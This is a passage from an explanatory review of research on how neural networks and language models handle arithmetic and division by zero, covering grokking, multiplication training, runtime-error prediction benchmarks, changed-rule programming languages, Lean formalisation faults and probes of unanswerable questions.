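The network did not always generalise, however. For the formula x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised its training examples, even when they made up 95 per cent of the table. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the training share was between 25 and 30 per cent, removing one more percentage point of the table increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Penalising large weights helped more than most other changes, roughly halving the data the network needed.

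Power and colleagues restricted the divisor y in their division task to the numbers from 1 to 96, since division by zero has no answer in this system either. Another of their tasks includes y = 0, but it divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so the network only ever subtracts zero. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also uses divisors from 1 upwards. Its networks have tokens only for the numbers, the operation and the equals sign, so they could not have answered "undefined" anyway.

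Leaving out zero also makes the task less like division. When only remainders after dividing by 97 count, each number from 1 to 96 is a power of one particular number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. Power and colleagues point out that this makes division of nonzero numbers the same as subtraction on a clock with 96 hours, apart from the names of the numbers. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its data distinguished the two tasks, and it needed about as much data for division as for subtraction. Zero is not a power of that particular number, so including it would break the match with subtraction.

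Adding zero divisors to the table, with "undefined" as the answer, would be easy but would reveal little, since the network could solve all 97 of these problems by learning a single association between a zero divisor and "undefined".

### Common numbers and common formulas

Ordinary training text contains some numbers much more often than others, and early models were much more accurate with the common ones. A model that calculated reliably would do equally well with both. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, whose training text is public, and counted how often each number occurred in it. Given two worked examples, GPT-J got 36 per cent of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. It got 88 per cent of additions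 right, with a gap of 17 points.

Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in GPT-J's training data. Part of the gap may arise because small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. The gap almost disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires writing a 0 at the end.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on two formulas of similar difficulty. The first, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears on many web pages. The second, multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, has no common use. GPT-4 got 33 per cent right with the common formula and none with the rare one. For an input of 328, it correctly gave 622.4 with the first formula, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the second. To check whether less familiar answers could explain the failures, the researchers also chose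 inputs for each formula so that the correct answers matched. GPT-4 then got 44 per cent right with the common formula and still none with the rare one.

These results come from older models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before answering. It did about equally well on both formulas. Frequency still mattered in some harder tasks. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. The researchers suspected that o1 was too good at the easier tasks for a difference to show. o1 dates from September 2024 and is now old too, so the size of any remaining effect on arithmetic in current models is an open question.

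Neither of these arithmetic tests included division by zero. If frequency in the training data still matters, it should help a model answer 7 ÷ 0, a common question with a common answer, but help little with 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,591), where the divisor is also zero.

### Networks built to divide

Some researchers have tried to make division easier to learn by building it into a network. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) presents a design that raises each input to the power of its weight. A weight of 1 multiplies by the input and a weight of −1 divides by it, so training only has to find the right weights. It does not always find them. When a module had to pick two numbers out of ten and divide one by the other, the paper's best design succeeded in 91.6 per cent of 225 runs.

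These modules do badly when the divisor is close to zero. Even when Mistry and colleagues set the weights to their ideal values, leaving the modules nothing to learn, the errors grew as the divisors shrank. The problem comes from division itself. Increasing x from 1 to 1.0001 lowers 1 ÷ x by about 0.0001, but the same increase from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers it from 10,000 to 5,000. Tiny rounding errors in the input can therefore become large errors in the output, and the adjustments that training makes to the weights become just as erratic. In *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020), Madsen and Johansen even suggested that supporting division was undesirable.

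One module adds a small constant to the absolute value of each input so that it never divides by exactly zero. If the constant is 0.00001, the module computes 1 ÷ 0.0001 as roughly 9,091 instead of 10,000, and 1 ÷ 0 as 100,000. A smaller constant would make the first answer more accurate and the second one larger. Without the constant, the module can't handle a zero.

A language model doesn't have this problem, because its output isn't limited to numbers. The difficulty is recognising when to answer "undefined".

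### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

To recognise a disguised division by zero such as 7 ÷ (1,234 × 5,678 − 7,006,652) without writing out any steps, a model has to get every digit of the product right. Standard training is surprisingly bad at teaching this. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, and it got less than 1 per cent of the products right. A larger, twelve-layer transformer did no better.

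The failure was not spread evenly over the digits. The models quickly learned the last two digits of the product and the first, and later the third from the end, but never the four in between. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The fourth from the end depends on four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on six more. With the digits of the two numbers labelled a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … from the right, the running total for position k is

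ĉₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + the carry from position k − 1

The last digit of the total ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is carried. In the models that failed, a probe could not read these totals accurately, and changing a digit of the question often barely affected the middle digits of the answer when it should have changed them.

The same kind of transformer can learn the task if it is trained differently. Bai and colleagues first included the written steps in each training example, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34, and then removed them a few at a time until only the question and the answer remained. A model with two layers and four attention heads then got every product right without writing any steps. It had learned to compute products of single digits, store them at earlier tokens and retrieve them when needed. In another experiment, the researchers kept the standard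 training but also rewarded the model for representing ĉₖ internally, which was enough for it to learn the middle digits too.

So standard training failed to find a solution that the network could represent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to the layout instead. Writing the numbers in a single line places digits that must be combined far apart. On a two-dimensional grid, the calculation needs only repeated steps between neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. The two explanations are compatible, because written steps and a better layout both break one distant dependency into several easy ones.

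Bai and colleagues' result suggests where a near miss would be hardest to detect, though they didn't study division. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652, so the example above is undefined. Subtracting 7,007,652 instead makes the divisor −1,000 and the answer −0.007. The two subtracted numbers differ only in the fourth digit from the end, which the failed models never learned to predict.

### Training a model on every step

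Researchers can train a model to carry out a method rather than leave it to discover one. In *Executing Arithmetic*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on single steps of calculations. Each example showed the current state, including the digits reached and the carry, and the model had to write the next state. By repeating such steps, it got 98.6 per cent of additions of 100-digit numbers right. The same model trained to write the answer directly got none right, and GPT-4o got 43 per cent. In most of the tests, the model trained on steps made more mistakes converting the question into the required format, with the digits reversed, than in the calculation.

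Their procedure for division of whole numbers works by repeated addition:

1. Set the answer to 0 and a running total to the divisor.
2. If the total is greater than the number being divided, stop.
3. Otherwise add 1 to the answer, add the divisor to the total, and go back to step 2.

For 4,513 ÷ 1,504, the totals are 1,504, 3,008, 4,512 and 6,016, so the procedure stops with an answer of 3. For 7 ÷ 0, the total stays at 0, so a model that followed the steps perfectly would never stop, as with the old mechanical calculators. The test problems all had answers from 1 to 15, so none had a zero divisor. The model got 99.3 per cent of them right, which is less impressive than the score for addition because the model trained to answer directly got 98.4 per cent.

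Computing an answer is not always better than imitating one. A model that has merely memorised "undefined" gets 7 ÷ 0 right, while a model that executes the algorithm never finishes unless someone has included a check for a zero divisor.

A model can also learn steps that work in training and fail later. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes this for sorting, where training on the same task can produce either of two methods. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) constructs faulty rules for addition and multiplication that reproduce the training steps, much as quus reproduces small sums. Yet several networks trained in that study learned rules that kept working. After training on numbers of at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication, they added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit ones. These networks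 were not standard transformers, and success depended on the training schedule.

*Sketchpad* (2026) certifies a trained model by enumeration rather than estimating its accuracy from a sample. It covers division and square roots. Engineers have this kind of guarantee for a calculator, but rarely for a neural network.

### From small models to large ones

Most of the networks in these experiments are far smaller than a chatbot and learned only one kind of task. Larger models are not always better at finding a general method. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that small transformers were pushed towards finding the pattern in their arithmetic problems, while larger ones soon began memorising the problems. One model in that study correctly answered every unseen single-digit problem, such as 5 + 7, but got no additions right when the numbers went up to 19.

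That result may not carry over to chatbots, because a few hundred sums are easy to memorise and the sums in a chatbot's training text are much more varied. Models do seem to get better at multiplication once they are large enough. Bai and colleagues' twelve-layer model failed at it, but they cite another team's model with 2 billion weights that reached 95 per cent accuracy. The models in the zero experiment also answered without a chain of thought, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing larger models and adding a chain of thought.

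Small models are most useful for showing what training can produce. One transformer that memorises half of a table and later fills in the missing half is enough to refute the claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only repeat what it has seen. A failure is weaker evidence, since a larger model or a different training curriculum may succeed, as the multiplication experiments show. The failure with zero is somewhat stronger evidence, because it persisted across a thousandfold range of model sizes and the training problems barely constrained what zero means. Chatbot developers have no reason to create those conditions. Their training data includes text about zero from the start, in textbooks, programming manuals and arguments about whether 1 ÷ 0 is infinity.

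## Predicting programs that fail, and following changed rules

Training text contains huge numbers of programs, but it seldom records what each one does with a particular input. A question about a program's result is therefore hard to answer from memory, and anyone can settle the right answer by running the program. Code is also a natural place to find a disguised zero, because the divisor often becomes zero only after several steps:

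```python
def average_gap(times):
    gaps = len(times) - 1
    return (times[-1] - times[0]) / gaps

print(average_gap([12]))
```

This function computes the average gap between successive times. The list `[12]` has only one item, so `gaps` is 0 and Python raises ZeroDivisionError. With `[12, 19]`, the program prints 7.0. Neither version contains the characters "/ 0", so a model has to follow the steps to tell them apart. Many chatbots can run such a program, but to test what a model can work out by itself, researchers give it only the code and the input.

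### Naming the exception

*Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (2022) describes neural networks trained for this task on 2.4 million Python programs from programming contests. Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *THROWBENCH*, gave a similar task to six open language models for code without training them for it. They collected 2,466 short programs in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, with a median length of 18 lines. Most were contest entries that had crashed on a test input, and about 9 per cent ran normally. The prompt contained the program, the input and a list of possible exceptions. The model had to name the exception the program would raise or answer that there was none.

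Prenner and Robbes scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For division by zero, precision is the share of the model's "division by zero" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real divisions by zero that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the 834 Python programs in the benchmark, 72 divide by zero. If a model answered "ZeroDivisionError" 90 times and was right 54 times, its precision would be 60 per cent (54 of 90), its recall 75 per cent (54 of 72) and its F1 67 per cent. A model that always gave that answer would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 16 per cent.

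Across all exceptions and languages, the models' F1 ranged from 19 to 38 per cent. They did much better on division by zero:

| Language | Programs that divide by zero | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 72 | 38% | 70% |
| Java | 71 | 36% | 70% |
| C# | 51 | 11% | 73% |
| Ruby | 52 | 35% | 59% |

All six models scored higher on division by zero than on exceptions overall in each of the four languages, though the difference was small for one model in C#.

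Part of the reason may be that a division by zero needs a division or remainder sign, which is visible in the code, whereas a number can grow too large in almost any line that does arithmetic. One of the Java programs reads two numbers, n and m, from the input "-1 0" and tests whether n / m equals 1. A model could correctly predict the failure with the heuristic that a program fails if it contains a division sign and its input contains a 0, without working out which number is the divisor.

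The list of options may also have helped, since the name ZeroDivisionError is a reminder to look for a zero. But the name can't have mattered much, because the six models averaged 53 per cent in Java, where the same failure is called ArithmeticException, and 50 per cent in Python.

The models were bad at recognising programs that work. Their F1 for "no exception" was at most 31 per cent in every language. Prenner and Robbes did not also test the models on each failing program with a harmless input, such as "-1 1" for the Java example, so we can't tell from their results whether the models followed the program or reacted to a division sign. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 34 billion weights, and Prenner and Robbes left chain-of-thought prompting to future work.

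### A prompt that leaves no room for failure

Much newer models can do worse than this if the question seems to require an ordinary value. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model is given a short Python function and an input and has to write the output. They altered the inputs at random and set aside the 834 cases in which the new input made the function fail.

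The benchmark's usual prompt asks for the output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" and does not mention exceptions. Spiess and colleagues then added an instruction to give the exception's type and message if the code raises one, along with one worked example about a list index. The share of failing cases in which each model named the right exception rose sharply:

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
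|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72% | 88% |

The extra lines contained almost no information about Python, so GPT-5.2 must already have been able to work out most of these failures. Under the original prompt, it usually gave a value anyway. A tester who saw only the 15 per cent would have badly underestimated the model. Likewise, if a prompt requires a number for 7 ÷ 0, answering with one is weak evidence that the model can't recognise a zero divisor.

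A prompt that mentions exceptions might also lead a model to predict them where none occur. To check, Spiess and colleagues tested the models on inputs that cause no failure, using a version of the prompt that also reminded them to track data types. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81 to 76 per cent. In about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously got right, it now wrongly predicted an exception. The other two models did no worse than before.

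GPT-5.2's results on the benchmark's original inputs are harder to explain. It got 99 per cent of them right with the original prompt and 76 per cent with the new one. With the original prompt, its score also dropped to about 76 per cent when the researchers renamed the variables or rewrote the functions in equivalent ways, and to 80 per cent when they changed the inputs. A model that had memorised part of the published benchmark might behave like this, but the study did not establish that GPT-5.2 had done so. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 95 per cent through all these changes.

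Only five of the 834 failures were divisions by zero. With the original prompt, GPT-5 Nano identified all five, Gemini 3 Pro four and GPT-5.2 one. Five cases are far too few to rank the models. The new prompt's large gains come almost entirely from other exceptions, such as those caused by using a value of the wrong type.

Another 36 failures were infinite loops. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64 per cent of them, GPT-5 Nano 28 per cent and GPT-5.2 none. Possibly none of these loops involved division, but a program that divides by repeated subtraction also loops forever when the divisor is zero. A model that has learned only to associate zero divisors with ZeroDivisionError would be wrong about that program.

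Long runs were harder for most models, even when the program did not fail. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as whether to repeat a loop. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy fell from 59 per cent for runs with at most one decision to 34 per cent for runs with more than 27. The two groups contained different functions, so the number of decisions may not be the only cause. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. For most of the others, a divisor that reaches zero on the thirtieth pass through a loop would presumably be harder to catch than one that is zero from the start.

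### When × means ÷

A model can predict what Python does partly because it has read so much about Python. To find out whether models can follow rules they have not read before, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, put the rules of a small programming language into the prompt and then changed them. The language, C*, looks like a cut-down version of C. Two of its rules deal with division:

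- If v₂ ≠ 0 and v₃ = v₁ / v₂, then the expression v₁ / v₂ becomes v₃.
- If v₂ = 0, then the expression v₁ / v₂ becomes ERROR and the program stops.

In one altered version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracts and − adds, while * divides and / multiplies. They also swapped "less than" and "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that hardly ever appears in training text, and defined each letter in the prompt.

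The swap does strange things to zero. The following expressions are an illustration, not results from the study, and division in C* drops any remainder:

| Expression | Usual rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 * 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 / 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 / 0 | error | 0 |
| 8 * 0 | 0 | error |
| 7 * (3 − 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 7 * (3 + 3) | 42 | error |

Under the swapped rules, 8 / 0 means 8 × 0, which is 0, and 8 * 0 means 8 ÷ 0, which is an error. The last line also divides by zero, though the zero isn't written out. Since + subtracts, the bracket is 3 − 3, and * divides 7 by it. A stored link between "/ 0" and "undefined" gives the wrong answer for 8 / 0 and doesn't help with the last line.

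Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models. In the main task, a model had to predict the value of every variable at the end of a program. These are some of the scores on 162 short programs written by people, with the language's rules given in their most detailed form:

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
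| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The researchers summarise the losses as reaching 40 to 60 percentage points, but some were larger, as the first row shows.

The models had little trouble reading the rules. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of them matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, including under the swap. They also did much better with unknown letters than with familiar signs given new meanings. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B could evidently follow a definition of division from the prompt when the symbol was new to it, but when the prompt gave that definition to *, the model usually used the meaning it had learned in training.

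As in long multiplication, one lapse is enough to spoil the final values, so a model that scores 3 per cent may have followed the new rules far more often than that. Writing out the steps did not prevent these lapses. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini got 65 per cent of the programs right under the usual rules and 3 per cent under the swapped ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a language model can set aside what a symbol usually means, but the model's success depended on program length. On machine-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69 per cent under the usual rules and 39 per cent under the swapped ones.

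All the programs ran to completion, so no model had to apply the rule that division by zero is an error. The study is about arithmetic and logic under changed rules in general.

### A zero divisor under changed rules

Some of the same researchers filled this gap a few months later in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). They made five faulty copies of each of 491 working C* programs. One copy divides by zero, and another computes a remainder with zero as the divisor. The other three contain faults unrelated to arithmetic, such as using a variable before declaring it. A model had to decide whether each program would run and, if not, give the number of the rule it broke. The six kinds of program were equally common, so random guessing would score about 17 per cent.

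Some of the zero divisors are easy to see. In one example, the researchers changed the line `a = 3045` to `a = (3045 / 0)`. Under the usual rules, a model could catch every case like this by looking for "/ 0". In another example, the program sets n to 0 inside a loop and divides by n on the next line. The working copy of a program is not a close comparison, since it lacks the inserted division altogether.

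Swapping the symbols makes this a better test. The researchers rewrote the programs to match the new rules, so the faulty line would read `a = (3045 * 0)`, which now divides by zero but looks like a harmless multiplication to a reader who relies on habit.

With the simpler of two ways of writing the rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99 per cent on the short programs written by people when they used the usual symbols, 98 per cent with new symbols and 77 per cent with swapped ones. With the more detailed rules, it scored 98, 88 and 71 per cent.

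The model's 98 per cent accuracy with new symbols is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can recognise division by zero without its usual sign. Divisions by zero made up a sixth of the programs, so even if all the model's mistakes were on those programs, it still got at least 85 per cent of them right, including the rule number. It can't have done this by looking for the characters "/ 0", because the programs no longer contained them. A cruder heuristic, such as treating any new symbol before a 0 as a fault, would also have flagged harmless additions and multiplications in the working programs.

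The swap shows how fragile the ability is. Marinov and colleagues report that the models became less accurate on division by zero when `*` meant division, and they suspect the models are biased towards the symbol's ordinary meaning. A model that missed every division by zero and made no other mistakes would score 83 per cent. The three strongest models scored between 71 and 81 per cent on the short programs, so overlooking lines like `3045 * 0` could account for many of their mistakes. Across all versions of the rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's most common mistake on these programs was to judge a faulty program to be free of errors.

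Weaker models showed a different pattern. Across all the models, the median loss on short programs was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 points with new ones. Many of the smaller models apparently struggled to use unfamiliar definitions at all, so they benefited less from symbols that had no old associations.

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the earlier benchmark suggest that larger models would do better, at least on short programs. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest large commercial model in any of these experiments, and later models may well score higher.

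### Writing statements for Lean

Lean defines x ÷ 0 as 0, a changed convention that applies in real work with language models. Researchers use language models to translate mathematical problems into Lean and then to prove the translated statements. Lean can't check whether a translated statement means the same as the original problem.

Translating a statement about division into Lean can make a true statement false or a false one true. A textbook might say that x ÷ x = 1 and leave readers to assume that x is not zero. If a model translates this for all real numbers without adding that condition, the result is false in Lean and can't be proved. The statement "some number x satisfies 1 ÷ x = 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic but easy to prove in Lean by choosing x = 0, because Lean defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0.

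Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such problems in five collections of Lean statements that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Their program looked for divisions, remainders and inverses, tried to prove that the divisor could not be zero, and issued a warning when it found no proof. It issued 1,518 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which together contain 10,318 problems. There are fewer real faults than warnings, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms, for example when a statement guarantees a nonzero divisor in a way the program doesn't recognise.

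According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, language models translated most such benchmarks from ordinary mathematical writing. The models therefore probably left out many of the missing conditions, but the audit did not compare the models with human translators, who also forget to rule out zero.

Faulty statements distort the scores of models that try to prove them. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had proven faults of various kinds. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to solve. After the corrections, one model solved three problems and the other solved two.

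Lean's subtraction can create a zero divisor that the original problem didn't have. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so it truncates 3 − 5 to 0. The expression 7 ÷ (3 − 5) then becomes 7 ÷ 0, which Lean evaluates as 0, although the ordinary answer is −3.5. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, class truncated subtraction and whole-number division among the errors that are easy to miss because Lean accepts the code. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant 28 kinds of error in correct statements, and trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model reached an F1 of 88 per cent at judging whether a statement matched its original. Because the researchers planted the errors, their data don't show how often models make them unprompted.

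The same difficulty arises with other filler values. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) gives an example from geometry, a Lean function that returns 0 as the dimension of any infinite-dimensional space. The paper warns that a reviewer has to know the filler value of every function in a statement to read it correctly.

Some developers put Lean's convention into their prompts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives a list of Lean's filler values to a model that judges whether statements are provable, with a warning that 1/0 = 0 can make an otherwise true equation false. A prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tells a model that division by zero gives 0, and asks it to substitute such values and check that the statement still matches the problem. These instructions suggest that the developers did not trust models to remember the convention unaided, but no one seems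 to have measured how often a model would forget it for division by zero without a reminder.

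## Questions with no answer: what models recognise and what they reply

The most direct test would be to ask many chatbots "What is 7 ÷ 0?" and count the correct replies, but published counts are hard to find. Researchers who test arithmetic usually leave out zero divisors, and those who test unanswerable questions mostly use word problems with missing information. The closest evidence comes from a study that mixed division by zero with other impossible questions and measured the models' internal states before they replied.

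### Why arithmetic tests leave out zero

*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 401 problems, including 25 divisions of positive whole numbers up to 100. GPT-4 got every division right and the ChatGPT of the time got 80 per cent right, but none of the problems in this set of divisions had zero as the divisor.

A zero divisor would have broken the test anyway. The researchers calculated the correct answers in Python, which would have raised ZeroDivisionError. Their grading program took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it would have taken 0 as the answer from "7 ÷ 0 is undefined". It would have counted the single word "undefined" as a failure because it contains no number.

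The program behind *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* draws both numbers at random from −1,000 to 1,000 and draws the divisor again if it is zero. Without that step, a zero divisor would come up about once in 2,001 divisions, or once or twice in the 3,000 that each open model received. The researchers wanted every problem to have exactly one correct answer, and their grading program accepts only a number as the answer to a division problem.

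These choices are sensible for measuring accuracy, but they leave 7 ÷ 0 untested. A test that included it would also have to catch models that call everything undefined. *When Not to Answer* (2024) does the equivalent for word problems by scoring GPT models both on abstaining from unanswerable questions and on solving answerable ones.

### A signal before the reply

Du and Hu compiled two sets of 800 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt has an answer and the other breaks a rule of mathematics or of Python. The mathematical set has 50 pairs for each of 16 kinds of impossibility, including division by zero (84 ÷ 0) and the remainder after dividing by zero (23 mod 0). The Python set has 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of failure, including division by zero (`1 / 0`). Du and Hu left out 0⁰ because standard conventions give it a value.

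They gave the prompts to 11 open models with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. One can picture such a state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for a single direction in this space that separated impossible prompts from answerable ones:

1. They found the 100 directions in which the states for answerable prompts varied most, and removed them from every state. These directions mostly reflect things like topic and phrasing.
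2. They averaged what remained for the impossible prompts, μ_I, and for the answerable prompts, μ_A.
3. They took the direction from one average to the other, d = (μ_I − μ_A) / ‖μ_I − μ_A‖.
4. They scored each new prompt by how closely its own state pointed along d.

They fitted the direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. They measured the separation with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Suppose three impossible prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answerable ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The impossible prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

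The mean AUC over the 22 combinations of model and prompt set was 0.939, meaning that the impossible prompt scored higher in about 94 of every 100 pairings. The lowest AUC was 0.841. Without the first step, the mean was 0.907.

Du and Hu also report results for each kind of prompt in an earlier group of eight models. Division by zero was among the easiest kinds to detect, with an AUC of 0.970 to 1.000 for plain division, 0.994 to 1.000 for remainders and 0.976 to 1.000 for division in Python. These are the most direct published measurements of how language models respond internally to division by zero, although a zero after a division sign is one of the easiest things in the set to spot.

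The signal is already present before posttraining, so learning to predict text is apparently enough to create it. In six models that had not yet been posttrained, the mean AUC on the mathematical prompts was 0.977.

### About half of the replies acknowledged the problem

A model can carry this signal and still give an ordinary answer. In one Python prompt, the model has to give the result of `(1).startswith("1")`. This raises an error, because 1 is a number and only text has a `startswith` operation. A model that answered "True" had treated the number as text.

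Du and Hu tested four models with 4 to 14 billion weights and classified each model's replies to about 50 impossible prompts from each set. A reply counted as acknowledging the problem if, for instance, it called the expression undefined or named the exception, but not if it gave a definite answer and then added a caveat. The published figures add up to 184 acknowledgements in 386 replies, or 48 per cent. The rate ranged from 31 per cent for Gemma 3 4B on Python to 58 per cent for Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B on mathematics. A language model helped to assign the labels, and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases.

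These figures combine all the kinds of impossibility. The rate for division by zero could be much higher because the case is so familiar, but the study doesn't report it separately.

None of the replies was a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer this". That is acceptable for 7 ÷ 0, because "undefined" is more informative than a refusal.

Du and Hu then changed the strength of the signal while the models were replying, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. In Mistral 7B, strengthening the signal made the model treat answerable prompts as invalid more often, by 33 percentage points on mathematics and 35 on Python. Weakening it made the model more often answer impossible prompts it had previously recognised as invalid, by 38 points on mathematics and 44 on Python. The results for the other three models were mixed. Neither change worked well for Qwen3 14B on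 mathematics, and large changes often turned the output into gibberish.

So the signal can affect what a model writes, which a probe alone could not have shown. But changing the signal artificially doesn't show how much the model relies on it otherwise. The signal is also largely separate from the one behind models' refusals of harmful requests.

Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility but do not reliably act on it. On this view, a model that gives a number for an impossible expression is failing to use information it has rather than lacking that information.

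### When the question lacks information

Most research on abstention is about questions that leave out a fact needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a good reply would ask for it. No further fact would give 7 ÷ 0 a value, so "I don't know" would be a poor reply to that question.

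Models may handle questions with missing information very differently from questions that break a rule. Du and Hu also asked their four models questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. The models almost never pointed this out, and none did so more than four times, although they acknowledged about half of the broken rules in mathematics and Python. Failures on questions with missing information are therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer 7 ÷ 0.

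Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For some of the mathematical questions, they deleted everything in a word problem except the final question. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in writing a chain of thought abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than similar models without that training. The two models sometimes expressed doubt in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer.

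Training may explain this. The study compared versions of one model from successive stages of posttraining and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. If a model practises only on problems with solutions, nothing in that practice rewards it for stopping when there is no solution. But the models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined such failures in five open reasoning models. The prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable or lacked information, but the models abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of the unanswerable problems. One problem was to calculate (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with no definition of ⊗.

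In some failures, the model invented an answer, in one case by making up a handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, the model repeated itself until it reached its 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating the same reasoning, it could then correctly abstain. The models could often explain correctly why the question was unanswerable, but the researchers had told them it was unanswerable by asking why. A good explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model had already reached that conclusion.

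Probing a model avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve asking the model anything. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes Liu and colleagues trained distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers also used a probe to detect when a model seemed to have recognised a flaw, and then prompted the model to abstain. This raised abstention to between 61 and 78 per cent, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than three percentage points in four of the models and rose slightly in the fifth.

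*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used two probes in each of seven models. A "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and a "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its reply. The unsolvable problems came from removing a fact or adding a contradiction. One problem was to count the licence plates that have two different letters, with the added condition that the two letters are the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. Its knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, but its verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

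The knowledge probes had AUCs from 0.655 to 0.872, and the verbalization probes from 0.831 to 0.937. The two sets of predictions agreed less closely when a model invented an answer than when it abstained. Telling a model that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the verbalization signal. In Gemma 4 31B, this hint changed only the verbalization signal in 35 per cent of unsolvable cases and only the knowledge signal in 7 per cent. Xiros and colleagues take this to mean that hints change a model's reply to a problem more than its knowledge of it.

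The design of the probes may account for part of that difference. The correct label for the knowledge probe depends on whether the problem is contradictory, which the prompt doesn't change. The researchers trained this probe on examples from all the prompts together, so training would have favoured ignoring the hints. The label for the verbalization probe depends on the model's reply, which the hints do affect.

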